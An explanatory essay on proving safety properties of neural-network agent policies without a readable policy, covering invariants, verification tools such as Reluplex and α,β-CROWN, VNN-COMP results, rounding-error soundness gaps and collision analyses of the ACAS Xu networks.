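# Verifying that an AI agent has a safe policy without being able to state that policy

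## Checking a policy that nobody can write down

Verifying an AI agent means establishing that it will meet some requirement before people rely on it. For most of the history of engineering, engineers verified designs they could read, such as circuit diagrams or control laws. Training an agent by machine learning instead produces a long list of numbers that determine what the agent does, and nobody, including the people who ran the training, can restate those numbers as rules that a person could follow.

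An overseer can sometimes prove that an agent is safe without being able to write down its policy. Proving that the agent never does a certain thing requires only some facts about it, and those facts can be far shorter than a description of everything it does. Most of the difficulty is in getting the facts, which depends on whether the overseer has the agent's parameters, can test the agent, has only someone else's claims about it, or has only a plan for an agent that hasn't been built.

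### A rule made of weights

A *policy* is the rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes policies in terms of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. The description uses a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of each next state after the agent acts. In the systems surveyed, the policy is a neural network that takes in a state and returns an action.

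In a textbook exercise, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. It receives four numbers (the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and angular speed of the pole) and pushes the cart left or right. A modest network for this might have two hidden layers of 64 units each and one output for each direction, and the agent pushes in the direction with the larger output. That makes 4,610 weights, counting the constant added at each unit. Anyone who has them can work out the agent's next push with 4,480 multiplications and some additions. The weights determine the action in every situation, so in this sense they give the policy completely.

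The network's weights and constants do not give its policy in a form that anyone can follow. Suppose each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds its constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network can then be written as a list of plain rules, because wherever the same units are switched on, the outputs are linear functions of the four observations. But the 64 units of the first layer can cut the four-dimensional input space into as many as 679,121 regions, and the second layer divides those further, so the full list is too long to be useful to a reader. For an agent built on a large language model, which has billions of weights and takes the whole history of an exchange as input, even making the list is infeasible.

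A *stated policy* is one described briefly and clearly enough for a person to read and follow, such as "push in the direction the pole is leaning". Most learned policies have no known stated form.

### What somebody does have to state

The safety requirement can be written down even when the policy cannot. A *safety property* is a precise condition that the agent's behaviour must always meet, or may break only with a bounded probability. Marzari and colleagues give two examples for a robot that steers by lidar, a laser range-finder. First, the policy must never choose to go forward when an obstacle stands directly ahead, for any sensor reading within a fixed margin of the nominal reading. Second, no journey from a given set of starting states may reach a collision. An overseer can check the first property against the network alone, because it concerns a single decision. The second covers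 whole journeys, and a policy that passes a check at every step may still fail it because errors compound over a long run.

No method can check a requirement that nobody has made precise, such as "the robot should behave sensibly". A proof covers only the property as written, so a robot proven not to collide may still block a fire exit or drain its battery.

To judge whole journeys, an overseer also needs an *environment model*, a mathematical description of how the world responds to the agent's actions. A collision is an event in the *closed loop*, the policy and its environment affecting each other over time. Marzari and colleagues count this among the field's open problems. Most methods assume that the dynamics are known or closely approximated, but real systems face disturbances and changing conditions.

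A *verifier* is a program or procedure that decides whether to accept a claim of safety. It is *sound* if it never accepts a false claim, and *complete* if, given enough time, it accepts every true one. A verifier that rejects everything is trivially sound, and one that accepts everything is trivially complete. Of the tools that Marzari and colleagues compare, some are both sound and complete, many are only sound, and others offer guarantees that hold with high probability. When a claim is false, a verifier may be able to produce a *counterexample*, a concrete input or sequence of events in which the safety property fails. A sound but incomplete verifier can also stop without finding a proof or a counterexample, and this result is not evidence that the policy is dangerous.

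Much of the subject depends on objects that are hard to find but easy to check. Discovering that 8,633 is not prime takes some work, but confirming it takes almost none once somebody has written down 89 × 97. A *certificate* of safety is an object of this kind, and if it is valid, the safety property holds. The most common kind relies on an *invariant*, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once it is inside. If the invariant contains every starting state and no unsafe state, the agent is always safe. An overseer can check that a set is an invariant by looking only one step ahead from each state in it, even though the guarantee covers all future steps. Control engineers often describe such sets with Lyapunov and barrier functions.

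### An agent on a line

A small example of the scheme can be worked by hand. An agent on a line moves from position x to x + p(x), where p is its policy, and it must stay between −10 and 10. The formula x + p(x) is the environment model, and the two limits are the safety property. The policy may be a network of any size. The overseer knows only that |p(x)| ≤ 1 everywhere, that p(x) ≤ 0 for x from 9 to 10, and that p(x) ≥ 0 for x from −10 to −9.

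These facts make the whole interval from −10 to 10 an invariant. Take any x in it.

- If x lies from 9 to 10, the agent stands still or moves left by at most 1, so it lands between 8 and 10.
- If x lies from −10 to −9, the agent stands still or moves right by at most 1, so it lands between −10 and −8.
- If x lies strictly between −9 and 9, a step of at most 1 leaves the agent strictly between −10 and 10.

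In every case, the agent ends the step inside the interval. By induction, an agent that starts inside remains inside after every step.

Between −9 and 9, the proof uses only the size of p. The agents that satisfy the conditions include one that never moves, one that moves right at full speed until it reaches 9 and then goes back and forth around that point, and one that, in the middle, goes left if the seventeenth decimal of its position is even and right if it is odd. An overseer who has checked the conditions knows that the agent will never leave the interval, but not where in the interval it will be a minute from now. For the same reason, the proof doesn't help someone who wants the agent to do a job, such as reaching position 5.

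A verifier that accepts a policy exactly when these conditions hold is sound but not complete. A policy with p(9.2) = 0.5 breaks the condition for x from 9 to 10, yet that step takes the agent only to 9.7. The interval is an invariant exactly when p(x) lies between −10 − x and 10 − x for every x in it, which is a weaker requirement. A policy with p(9.8) = 0.4 violates it, because an agent that starts at 9.8 steps to 10.2. Some safe agents fail even this requirement. An agent that always starts at 0 and never moves is safe whatever its policy would do at 9.9, and the invariant that proves it is the single point 0.

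The proof depends on the environment model as much as on the policy. Suppose that wind can shift the agent by up to 0.1 at every step. An agent that stands still at 10 meets all the conditions, but the wind can push it to 10.1. To fix this, the conditions must require the policy to move the agent back towards the middle by at least 0.1 wherever x is 8.9 or more, and likewise on the other side. If the overseer never thought of the wind, the proof would still be valid for the model, but it wouldn't show that the agent is safe in the real environment.

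### Four overseers

How an overseer can establish the facts about p depends on what the overseer has access to. The first case is an overseer who has the weights but no readable description of them. The limit on the size of p may follow from the design, if the last unit of the network squeezes every output into the range from −1 to 1. The conditions near the two ends require bound computation, which works out limits on a network's output over a whole range of inputs at once, without anyone having to understand the network.

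Some overseers can only query the policy: they choose an x and see p(x). Even if they make ten thousand queries between 9 and 10 and every answer is negative, they can't rule out a spike above zero between two of the queried points. To do that, they need information beyond the answers. Suppose they know that p never changes faster than L per unit of distance, and they query points a distance h apart across the interval. If every answer is −Lh/2 or lower, p is never above zero in the interval, because no x is further than h/2 from a queried point. With L = 5 and a spacing of 0.001, this takes 1,001 queries, with every answer at or below −0.0025. But L depends on the inside of the network, and the overseer can't establish it from queries alone.

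An overseer may have neither the weights nor access to the agent, only another party's claim that the agent is safe. That party might be a company that keeps its weights secret, or an AI system more capable than the people who question it. A party that tries to convince a verifier, honestly or not, is usually called a *prover*. If the claim comes with a certificate that the overseer can check, the overseer doesn't need to trust the prover. Without one, the overseer has to find questions that a prover with a false claim could not answer consistently. The claim may also be true of some policy other than the one actually running.

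Verification is hardest when the overseer must judge a system that does not exist yet, as when an agent decides whether to approve a successor. The overseer has no weights to compute with and nothing to query, so it has to reason about every policy that might come out of the process that creates the system. Unlike in most real systems, this is easy for the agent on the line if its motor has a limiter that blocks any step longer than 1 and any outward step beyond 9 or −9, because the proof then covers any policy installed later.

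### Knowing that a safe strategy exists

Verifying that an agent has a safe policy is different from knowing that a good strategy exists, though the two are easy to confuse. The board game Hex is the clearest example of the second kind of knowledge. Two players take turns placing stones on a rhombus of hexagonal cells, n cells along each side, and each tries to join two opposite edges with an unbroken chain. Draws are impossible because a full board always contains exactly one winning connection.

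The mathematician John Nash found an argument that the first player can always win at Hex. The version in *Using Brouwer's fixed point theorem* (2014) starts from the fact that one of the two players must have a winning strategy, because the game is finite and cannot end in a draw. Suppose the second player has it. Then the first player can put a stone anywhere, ignore it, and follow the second player's strategy from then on, because the board is symmetric. If that strategy calls for the cell that holds the ignored stone, the first player puts a stone on any free cell and carries on. An extra stone of one's own never does harm in Hex, so the first player would win too. The two players cannot both win, so the first player must have the winning strategy.

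The argument never mentions a particular good move. Casco, Pacifico and Sanhueza (2026), in *Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards*, note that it gives no hint of how to play, and that explicit winning strategies are known only for relatively small boards. Their paper proves that on a 5×5 board the first player cannot guarantee a winning chain of fewer than seven stones, which nobody had proved before 2026. Fabiano and Hayward (2020), in *New Hex Patterns for Fill and Prune*, report that all the winning opening moves are known up to 9×9. For the 10×10 board, Hayward (2022), in *hex etc*, could give the outcome of only four of the 50 essentially different openings, two of them wins and two losses. For boards of 11×11 and larger, Hayward listed finding even one winning first move as an open problem. Progress is slow partly because deciding who wins an arbitrary Hex position is PSPACE-complete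 (Demer and Selinger, 2025, *On 3-terminal positions in Hex*), and computer scientists believe no fast method can solve such problems.

On an n×(n−1) Hex board, one row short of square, the winning strategy is easy to state. The player whose edges are closer together divides the cells into pairs and answers every move by taking the partner of the cell just played. The computer solutions of the square boards give no such simple rule. A University of Alberta page describes solutions for all 7×7 openings in the form of proof trees, which branch on each possible reply. A machine can follow such a tree, but a person would learn about as little from it about how to play 7×7 Hex as from a file of weights.

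Logicians distinguish knowing that some strategy wins, which they call knowledge *de dicto* ("of what is said"), from knowing of a particular strategy that it wins, which they call knowledge *de re* ("of the thing"). The 2025 paper *Epistemic Skills* expresses the difference by the order of two symbols, K for "the agent knows that" and ∃x for "there is an x such that". De dicto knowledge is written K∃x φ(x), and de re knowledge is written ∃x Kφ(x).

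Belardinelli (2014), in *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies*, builds a logic of knowledge and strategies and tests it on a two-player game. Player A secretly picks 0 or 1, then player B picks 0 or 1. A wins if the numbers match, and B wins if they differ. B knows that one of her moves wins (de dicto knowledge), but because she can't see A's number, she doesn't know which move it is (de re knowledge). Belardinelli concludes that a player with only de dicto knowledge may be unable to carry out a winning strategy.

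A Hex player and player B in Belardinelli's game lack de re knowledge for different reasons. B lacks information, while a Hex player sees the whole board but lacks the computing power to work out its consequences. In a logic like Belardinelli's, a player knows whatever holds in every situation that looks the same to her, so a Hex player would know a winning strategy de re from the start. An overseer who holds a neural network's weights is in the Hex player's position, because she has all the information but can't compute everything that follows from it. An overseer who can only query the network also lacks information, as B does.

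### The policy in use

An overseer of a working agent needs neither of these kinds of knowledge, but does need to know whether the policy now in use is safe. There is usually no dispute that a safe policy exists, since the agent could stand still, but that is no evidence about the installed policy. Knowing that a particular other policy is safe is more useful, because the overseer could install that one instead, though the agent would usually perform worse. The same problem arises in Hex, where Nash's theorem does not establish whether a given program, playing first on an 11×11 board, follows a winning strategy. One loss would show that it does not, but even a million wins would leave the question open.

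Some work in logic also addresses this question. *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (2014) takes up earlier work by Jamroga and van der Hoek, in which one group can know that a particular strategy of another group achieves a goal. This resembles an overseer checking an agent, except that the overseer would have to know which strategy it is. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) comes closer. Earlier logics mostly assumed that players know all of each other's strategies or none of them, and this one allows anything in between. In one example, agent a can make either p or q true. An observer b can predict which only by knowing a's strategy, but even without knowing it, b knows that one of them will be true, because the rules of the game allow nothing else. If both outcomes are safe, b therefore knows that a will act safely without knowing which action a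 will take.

The proof about the agent on the line works the same way but covers a wider class of policies. The overseer knows that every function meeting the conditions on size and direction is a safe policy, and knows separately that the agent's policy meets those conditions. The overseer doesn't need to know which of these functions the agent is using. Widening the class reduces what the overseer has to find out about the agent, but makes it harder to prove that every policy in the class is safe.

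## Proofs about a single decision of a neural network

An overseer who has the weights can prove some facts about a policy. One example is the condition on the agent on the line that p(x) is not above zero for any x from 9 to 10. Such a property consists of a region of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and it holds if no input in the region gives a forbidden output. A verifier searches for a counterexample, and it proves the property if it shows that none exists.

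Marzari and colleagues call this step-wise verification and describe it as the most mature class of tools for learned policies.

Most networks in this field consist of ReLU units, which are on-off units like those in the pole-balancing network. ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. Two such units are enough to show how the methods work. The network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the distance of x from zero, so if x lies between −1 and 1, the output lies between 0 and 1. Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5 for these inputs. A person can see that this is true, but a verifier must derive it from the weights.

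### Solving for a counterexample

One approach turns the search for a counterexample into a set of constraints. The unknowns are the network's input x, the input and output of each unit, and the final output y. The constraints are the network's equations, the limits −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, and the forbidden condition y ≥ 1.5. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the property holds.

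If the equations were all linear, the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, would solve the problem quickly. But a ReLU unit is linear on each side of zero and not across it. A verifier could treat the two sides as separate cases and solve a linear problem for each combination of cases, but n units give up to 2^n combinations, which is about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made the approach practical by postponing these case splits. Its algorithm temporarily lets a unit's output be inconsistent with its input, and corrects the inconsistencies one at a time. In the paper's worked example, which has the same two units as f, the query is whether some input from 0 to 1 gives an output from 0.5 to 1.

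1. Every value starts at 0. The output y is too small, so the algorithm raises it to 0.5.
2. The two units must now add up to 0.5, so the algorithm raises the first unit's output to 0.5.
3. That unit has input 0 and output 0.5, which no ReLU allows. The algorithm raises its input to 0.5.
4. This forces x to be 0.5 and the second unit's input to be −0.5. The second unit's output is 0, as it should be, so every constraint holds.

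The algorithm has found the solution x = 0.5 without a single case split.

Tightening the limits on each value is enough to show that the query y ≥ 1.5 has no solution. Neither unit can output more than 1, so each would have to output at least 0.5. Both would then be on, which requires x ≥ 0.5 and x ≤ −0.5 at once. In larger networks, repairs and tightening often leave some units undecided, and Reluplex splits on a unit after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units settled all the others.

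### Bounding every output at once

Other verifiers compute bounds on the network's outputs over a region of inputs, and accept the property if those bounds exclude every forbidden output. The simplest version uses intervals, replacing each input and each computed value with a lower and an upper bound. To get the upper bound of a weighted sum, it uses the upper bound of each input with a positive weight and the lower bound of each input with a negative weight. A ReLU unit replaces negative bounds with zero.

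In the example, x and −x both lie between −1 and 1, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. These limits are valid but loose, because an output of 2 would need x to be 1 and −1 at the same time. Interval bounds ignore that both units receive the same x, so they fail to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

Splitting the region at zero fixes this. For x from 0 to 1, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1 and the second unit's output is exactly 0, so the sum lies between 0 and 1. The other half gives the same limits. The two halves cover the whole region, so the output never exceeds 1, which proves the property. The general procedure, called *branch and bound*, computes limits for each piece of the region, sets aside the pieces where the limits are tight enough to prove the property, and splits the remaining pieces again.

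Linear relaxation keeps track of x and so needs fewer cuts. It bounds each unit between two straight lines instead of two numbers. If a unit's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, ReLU(z) is at most u(z − l)/(u − l), the line joining its two end points, and at least az for any slope a from 0 to 1. In the example, ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels and leaves 1, which proves the property without a cut. In a deeper network, the verifier starts at the output and substitutes such lines layer by layer until it reaches the input. The result is one linear function of the input, and its highest value over a box lies at a corner.

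Linear relaxation is not exact either. Take t(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for x from −1 to 1. It is zero up to x = 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5, and falls back to zero at x = 1. The relaxation gives the upper bound (x + 1)/2 − a(2x − 1), where the verifier chooses the slope a. The best choice is a = 1/4, which cancels x and leaves a bound of 0.75, so the verifier can't yet prove that t never exceeds 0.6. If it splits the input range at x = 0, both units are off in the left half and t is 0. In the right half the first unit outputs x, and a = 1/2 gives a bound of exactly 0.5.

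The CROWN family of verifiers builds on linear relaxation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) outlines how the family's leading member, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound. The α stands for the slopes, which the tool can adjust to tighten the limit. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid limit, so the result is still sound if the tool stops adjusting early, though less precise.

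The β handles splits on a unit deep inside the network. Suppose a branch covers only the cases where the unit's input z is at least 0. For any β ≥ 0, adding βz to the output cannot lower it there. An upper limit on this sum over the whole region is therefore also an upper limit on the output in that branch. The tool adjusts β in the same way as the slopes, and runs on graphics processors. Once a branch has fixed every unit as on or off, the network is linear there and a linear program gives the exact answer. Branch and bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks, given enough time.

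### Why some networks defeat every method

Katz and colleagues proved that finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete. Their proof turns 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether its variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true.

The construction gives the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not C" becomes 1 − C. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the three terms of a clause, the network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), which is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network then adds up the results for all n clauses, and the sum is n exactly when every clause is true. If the forbidden output is n, a counterexample is an assignment that makes the formula true.

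Each input must also be exactly 0 or 1. The extra units that Katz and colleagues give to ensure this don't work, because they allow 0.5. The function t from the last example can replace them. Between 0 and 1, t is zero only at the two ends, so the forbidden condition can also require t to be zero for every variable. With this repair, the theorem holds. A verifier that was fast and correct on every ReLU network would also solve every 3-SAT formula quickly, and computer scientists believe that no program can.

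A counterexample is short, and an overseer can check it by running the network once. A proof that none exists can be as long as the whole tree of branches, so an overseer who is told that the property holds usually has to trust the software that produced that answer.

### The aircraft networks

The standard test case in this field is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other traffic. Its developers stored the advice for every situation in a table of more than 2 GB, which is more than certified aircraft hardware can easily hold. According to Katz and colleagues, neural networks trained to replace the table need less than 3 MB. Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these left the inputs between them unchecked.

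There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units. The five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak (1.5 degrees per second) and strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left and right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

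Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on a single network and some on nearly all of them, which made 171 cases. Reluplex proved 130, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time on five. The settled cases took a little over ten days in total. The property that took longest to check requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower. Checking it on 41 networks took about 110 hours and 1.5 million case splits, and Reluplex timed out on the other four.

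Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 violated one property, that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, and the researchers accepted this behaviour after looking into it. The other counterexample revealed a disagreement between the network and the original table that simulations had also shown, and the plan was to retrain the network.

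The size of the region greatly affects how long a proof takes. For one input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that changing each of the five numbers by up to 0.01 never changes the advisory. Proving the same for changes of up to 0.1 took 14,560 seconds, about four hours.

One of the properties amounts to "turn if the intruder is directly ahead and coming closer". It applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. The aircraft with the network must also be flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more. Under these conditions, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Reluplex proved this for 42 networks in just under eight hours. The property does not cover the other three, which are used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft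 will keep their vertical separation for at least a minute.

The proof guarantees that the network advises some turn for every input in that range. It doesn't fix the direction, so a network that advised left for one reading and right for the next would pass. It also doesn't cover an intruder 1,900 feet away or show that the turn prevents a collision. At these speeds the aircraft close 1,800 feet in under a second, and in that time even a strong turn changes the course by less than three degrees. Katz and colleagues left open whether following the advice avoids collisions, and researchers later found collisions in the closed loop, where the aircraft follows the network's advice.

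### How far the tools have come

Since 2020, an annual competition called VNN-COMP has compared verifiers on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes the 2025 round, which had 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of related problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earned 10 points whether it was a proof or a counterexample, a wrong answer lost 150, and no answer scored zero. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark got 100. The seven tools, from first to last, were α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox.

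The July 2026 round was larger, with 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and six extended ones. The table shows results Ladner and colleagues report for five of the tools on the 3,373 regular problems. The highest possible score was 2,400.

| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
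| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

SuperSimple, which finished ninth, is a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxation without branching. It found most of the counterexamples the winner found but little more than a quarter of the proofs. The gap in proofs gives an idea of how much branching contributes. Vibecheck was new in 2026. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

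Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems in the 2026 set within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of this network. The image changes they cover range from changes to a single pixel to small changes to every pixel.

A large network is not always harder to verify than a small one, because the difficulty depends heavily on how many units can be either on or off within the region. A tiny region around one image leaves most of them fixed. α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 problems about vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, which are simplified image networks of the same general design as large language models. No tool proved any of the 45 properties of three traffic-sign classifiers with one to two million mostly binary weights, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples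 to 36 of them.

The benchmark closest to language agents concerns two small classifiers that work on sentences, for example to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The benchmark requires the classifier to give the right answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains the numbers for a sentence and its rephrasings. The best tools proved or disproved this property in all 1,080 cases, and it failed in 662. The proofs cover a classifier with about 4,000 parameters, but not the language model that produces its inputs. A box may also miss a rephrasing that nobody thought of, and it contains many points that match no sentence.

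The competition checks proofs only indirectly. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the counterexample to see which is right. A proof that no tool contradicts counts as correct. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, far more than any other tool, and got full marks. The benchmark's proposers had already removed most of the problems with counterexamples, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. ACT may be right about all 200, but its score is weak evidence of that, and it gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

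Two other benchmarks address this weakness. One contains counterexamples that its designers made hard to find. The other consists of 100 networks built, much as in the hardness proof, from 3-SAT formulas with known answers. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require every tool to supply a proof that others can check.

### Exact numbers and rounded ones

Nearly all of these proofs treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, but a computer rounds after almost every operation. Rounding can also cause errors in the verifier itself. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed, and it measures the accumulated error and recomputes its equations if the error exceeds one in a million. Katz and colleagues state that this increases confidence but doesn't guarantee soundness.

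Rounding in the deployed network is a separate problem. The usual 64-bit format, double precision, stores 53 significant binary digits. It can't represent odd whole numbers above 2^53, so 2^53 + 1 rounds to 2^53. A computer that calculates 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right therefore gets 0, but it gets 1 if it calculates 2^53 − 2^53 + 1. In exact arithmetic both sums are 1, so a proof that the sum is always at least 0.5 would be correct, but its conclusion would be false for a computer that adds in the first order.

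Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) generalize this example in *No Soundness in the Real World*. A verifier that handles its own rounding correctly is sound about the exact network, but not necessarily about the network as deployed. They prove this for interval bounds and their refinements, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the outputs of some deployed networks. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because the deployed network still rounds. Deployed networks may also add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, so that one input has several possible outputs. The researchers designed their test networks to expose this problem, so the results don't show how often it matters in ordinary networks. The results do matter to an overseer who received the network from someone they don't trust.

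The gap also affects how VNN-COMP judges counterexamples. Earlier rounds accepted a counterexample that violated the property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly report a proof while another correctly reported a counterexample. Since 2026 the input must meet its conditions exactly. If the output meets its conditions only to within 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't count the result against a tool that reported a proof.

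An overseer can often allow for rounding error by requiring a property to hold by a margin. If a computer adds n numbers in any order, the error is at most about (n − 1) × u × S, where S is the sum of their absolute values and u is 2^−53 in double precision or 2^−24 in the common 32-bit format. For a unit that adds 50 terms, none larger than 10 in absolute value, the 32-bit error is at most about 0.0015. Later layers can enlarge the error, but a verifier can carry its limits through the network. If the property holds by more than the final error, it also holds for the deployed network. In the example with 2^53, S is so large that the margin would have to be about 4, too large to be useful. The overseer can instead fix the order of operations in the deployed system. The result of Szász and colleagues allows interval bounds to cover the rounded output if the verifier follows the order that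 produces the extreme values.

The most direct way to account for rounding is to verify the program that runs, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why this matters. In exact arithmetic, the function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of ReLU, never decreases as x increases. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at about x = 15.000003, so a proof that relies on the function never decreasing would be wrong for the program.

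Manino and colleagues ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 C programs with known correct answers, ranging from single functions to whole networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3%, and none for the rest, so about one in five of their answers was wrong. The verifiers could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Proofs about the exact network are now possible for networks with 138 million parameters, while proofs about the running program are still difficult for networks hundreds of times smaller.

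## Proofs about how the policy and its surroundings behave over time

A policy can pass every check on single decisions and still cause an accident. Suppose the agent on the line has momentum, so that each action changes its speed by at most 1 instead of moving it directly. An overseer proves that the agent never accelerates outwards when it is beyond 9 or −9. If the agent reaches 9 at a speed of 5, it will land at 13 on the next step even if it brakes as hard as possible. It went wrong several steps earlier, at positions that the property doesn't cover.

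The ACAS Xu networks have the same gap. A network that alternated between strong left and strong right turns would satisfy the property about head-on approaches while keeping the aircraft almost on its original course. An agent's actions also determine which inputs it receives next. An overseer who wants to rule out accidents therefore has to analyse the closed loop formed by the agent and its surroundings.

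### Computing every state the agent can reach

*Reachability analysis* computes, for each time step, a set that contains every state the closed loop could be in. The program starts with the set of all possible initial states. It bounds the policy's actions over this set, as a verifier does for a single decision, and applies the environment model to get a set that contains every possible next state. It then repeats the calculation from the new set. If no set contains an unsafe state, the agent is safe for every step computed.

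The exact sets of reachable states usually have shapes too complicated to store, so the program encloses them in simpler ones, such as boxes. The analysis stays sound because each box contains every state in the set it encloses, but the box also contains states that the agent never reaches. If one of these extra states is unsafe, the program can't determine whether the agent is safe.

The extra states also carry over into every later step. Suppose the agent on the line, again without momentum, has the policy p(x) = −x/2 and starts between −1 and 1. Its next position is x − x/2 = x/2, so it halves its distance from 0 at every step. A program that bounds x and p(x) separately computes that p(x) lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and therefore that the next position lies between −1.5 and 1.5. Each further step multiplies these limits by 1.5. After six steps they are about −11.4 and 11.4, outside the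 safe range of −10 to 10, although the agent is within 0.016 of 0.

Splitting the starting interval in half keeps the limits within the safe range for seven steps instead of five. But the number of pieces needed grows exponentially with the number of steps, and a proof for 60 steps would need about 3.7 billion.

A better method, such as linear relaxation, tracks how p(x) depends on x, and in this example it gives the exact answer. With a real network and real physics, straight lines only approximate the true functions, so some error remains at every step. Marzari and colleagues note that such methods give looser results over longer horizons.

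### Collisions in ACAS Xu

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that an aircraft that follows the ACAS Xu networks never collides with an intruder. They assumed conditions that favour the networks, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys every advisory at once and turns at exactly the advised rate, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. They argue that a real system, which has to cope with much more, should at least be safe under these conditions.

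The aircraft may fly at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200, in any direction. An encounter starts with the two more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart. It counts as a collision, which aviation engineers call a near mid-air collision, if they come within 500 feet horizontally when they have no vertical separation left.

Bak and Tran change the system slightly before they analyse it, by rounding the positions, headings and speeds that the network receives, at first to steps of 500 feet, 1.5 degrees and 100 feet per second. The network then has a finite list of possible inputs, and a program can run it on each one to find its output. This requires no reasoning about the weights, so it works for a network of any size or type. The aircraft's motion in the model is not rounded.

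The search runs backwards from the collisions:

1. The program divides all possible collisions into small pieces, each with a range of positions, headings and speeds and a particular last advisory.
2. For each piece, it computes the set of states that the aircraft could have been in one second earlier.
3. It runs the networks on every rounded state in that set and keeps only the parts where a network would have given that advisory.
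4. It repeats the calculation from those parts. If nothing is left, no encounter leads to this piece. If the search gets back to a state where an encounter can start, it has found a collision course.

During a turn at a fixed rate, the positions and velocities one second later are a linear function of the current ones. The program can therefore compute the step backwards exactly, which avoids the growing error that comes from using boxes, but it has to handle a large number of pieces.

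If the method finds a collision in the rounded system that doesn't happen with the original networks, it halves the rounding steps in turn and tries again. Bak and Tran prove that this process ends with either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a collision in the original one.

The first attempt covered the whole operating range with 1,267,200 pieces. The search found collision courses in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed these courses with the original networks, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, an intruder at 1,113 feet per second approaches an aircraft flying at 140 feet per second. The network advises a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the aircraft is too slow to get away.

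In another case, a fast intruder comes from behind and the aircraft is already clear of its path. The network advises a right turn that leads the aircraft back into the path, and the two end up 254 feet apart. They wouldn't have collided without the advice. A third collision takes 159 seconds to develop. Shortly before the end, the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, so its measured direction jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. At that moment the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, and Bak and Tran consider the jump the likely cause.

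Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried a narrower range of speeds. For an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe with positions rounded in steps of 250 feet and speeds in steps of 50 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. For speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second the proof failed, and with finer rounding they found a collision in the original system at 964 feet per second.

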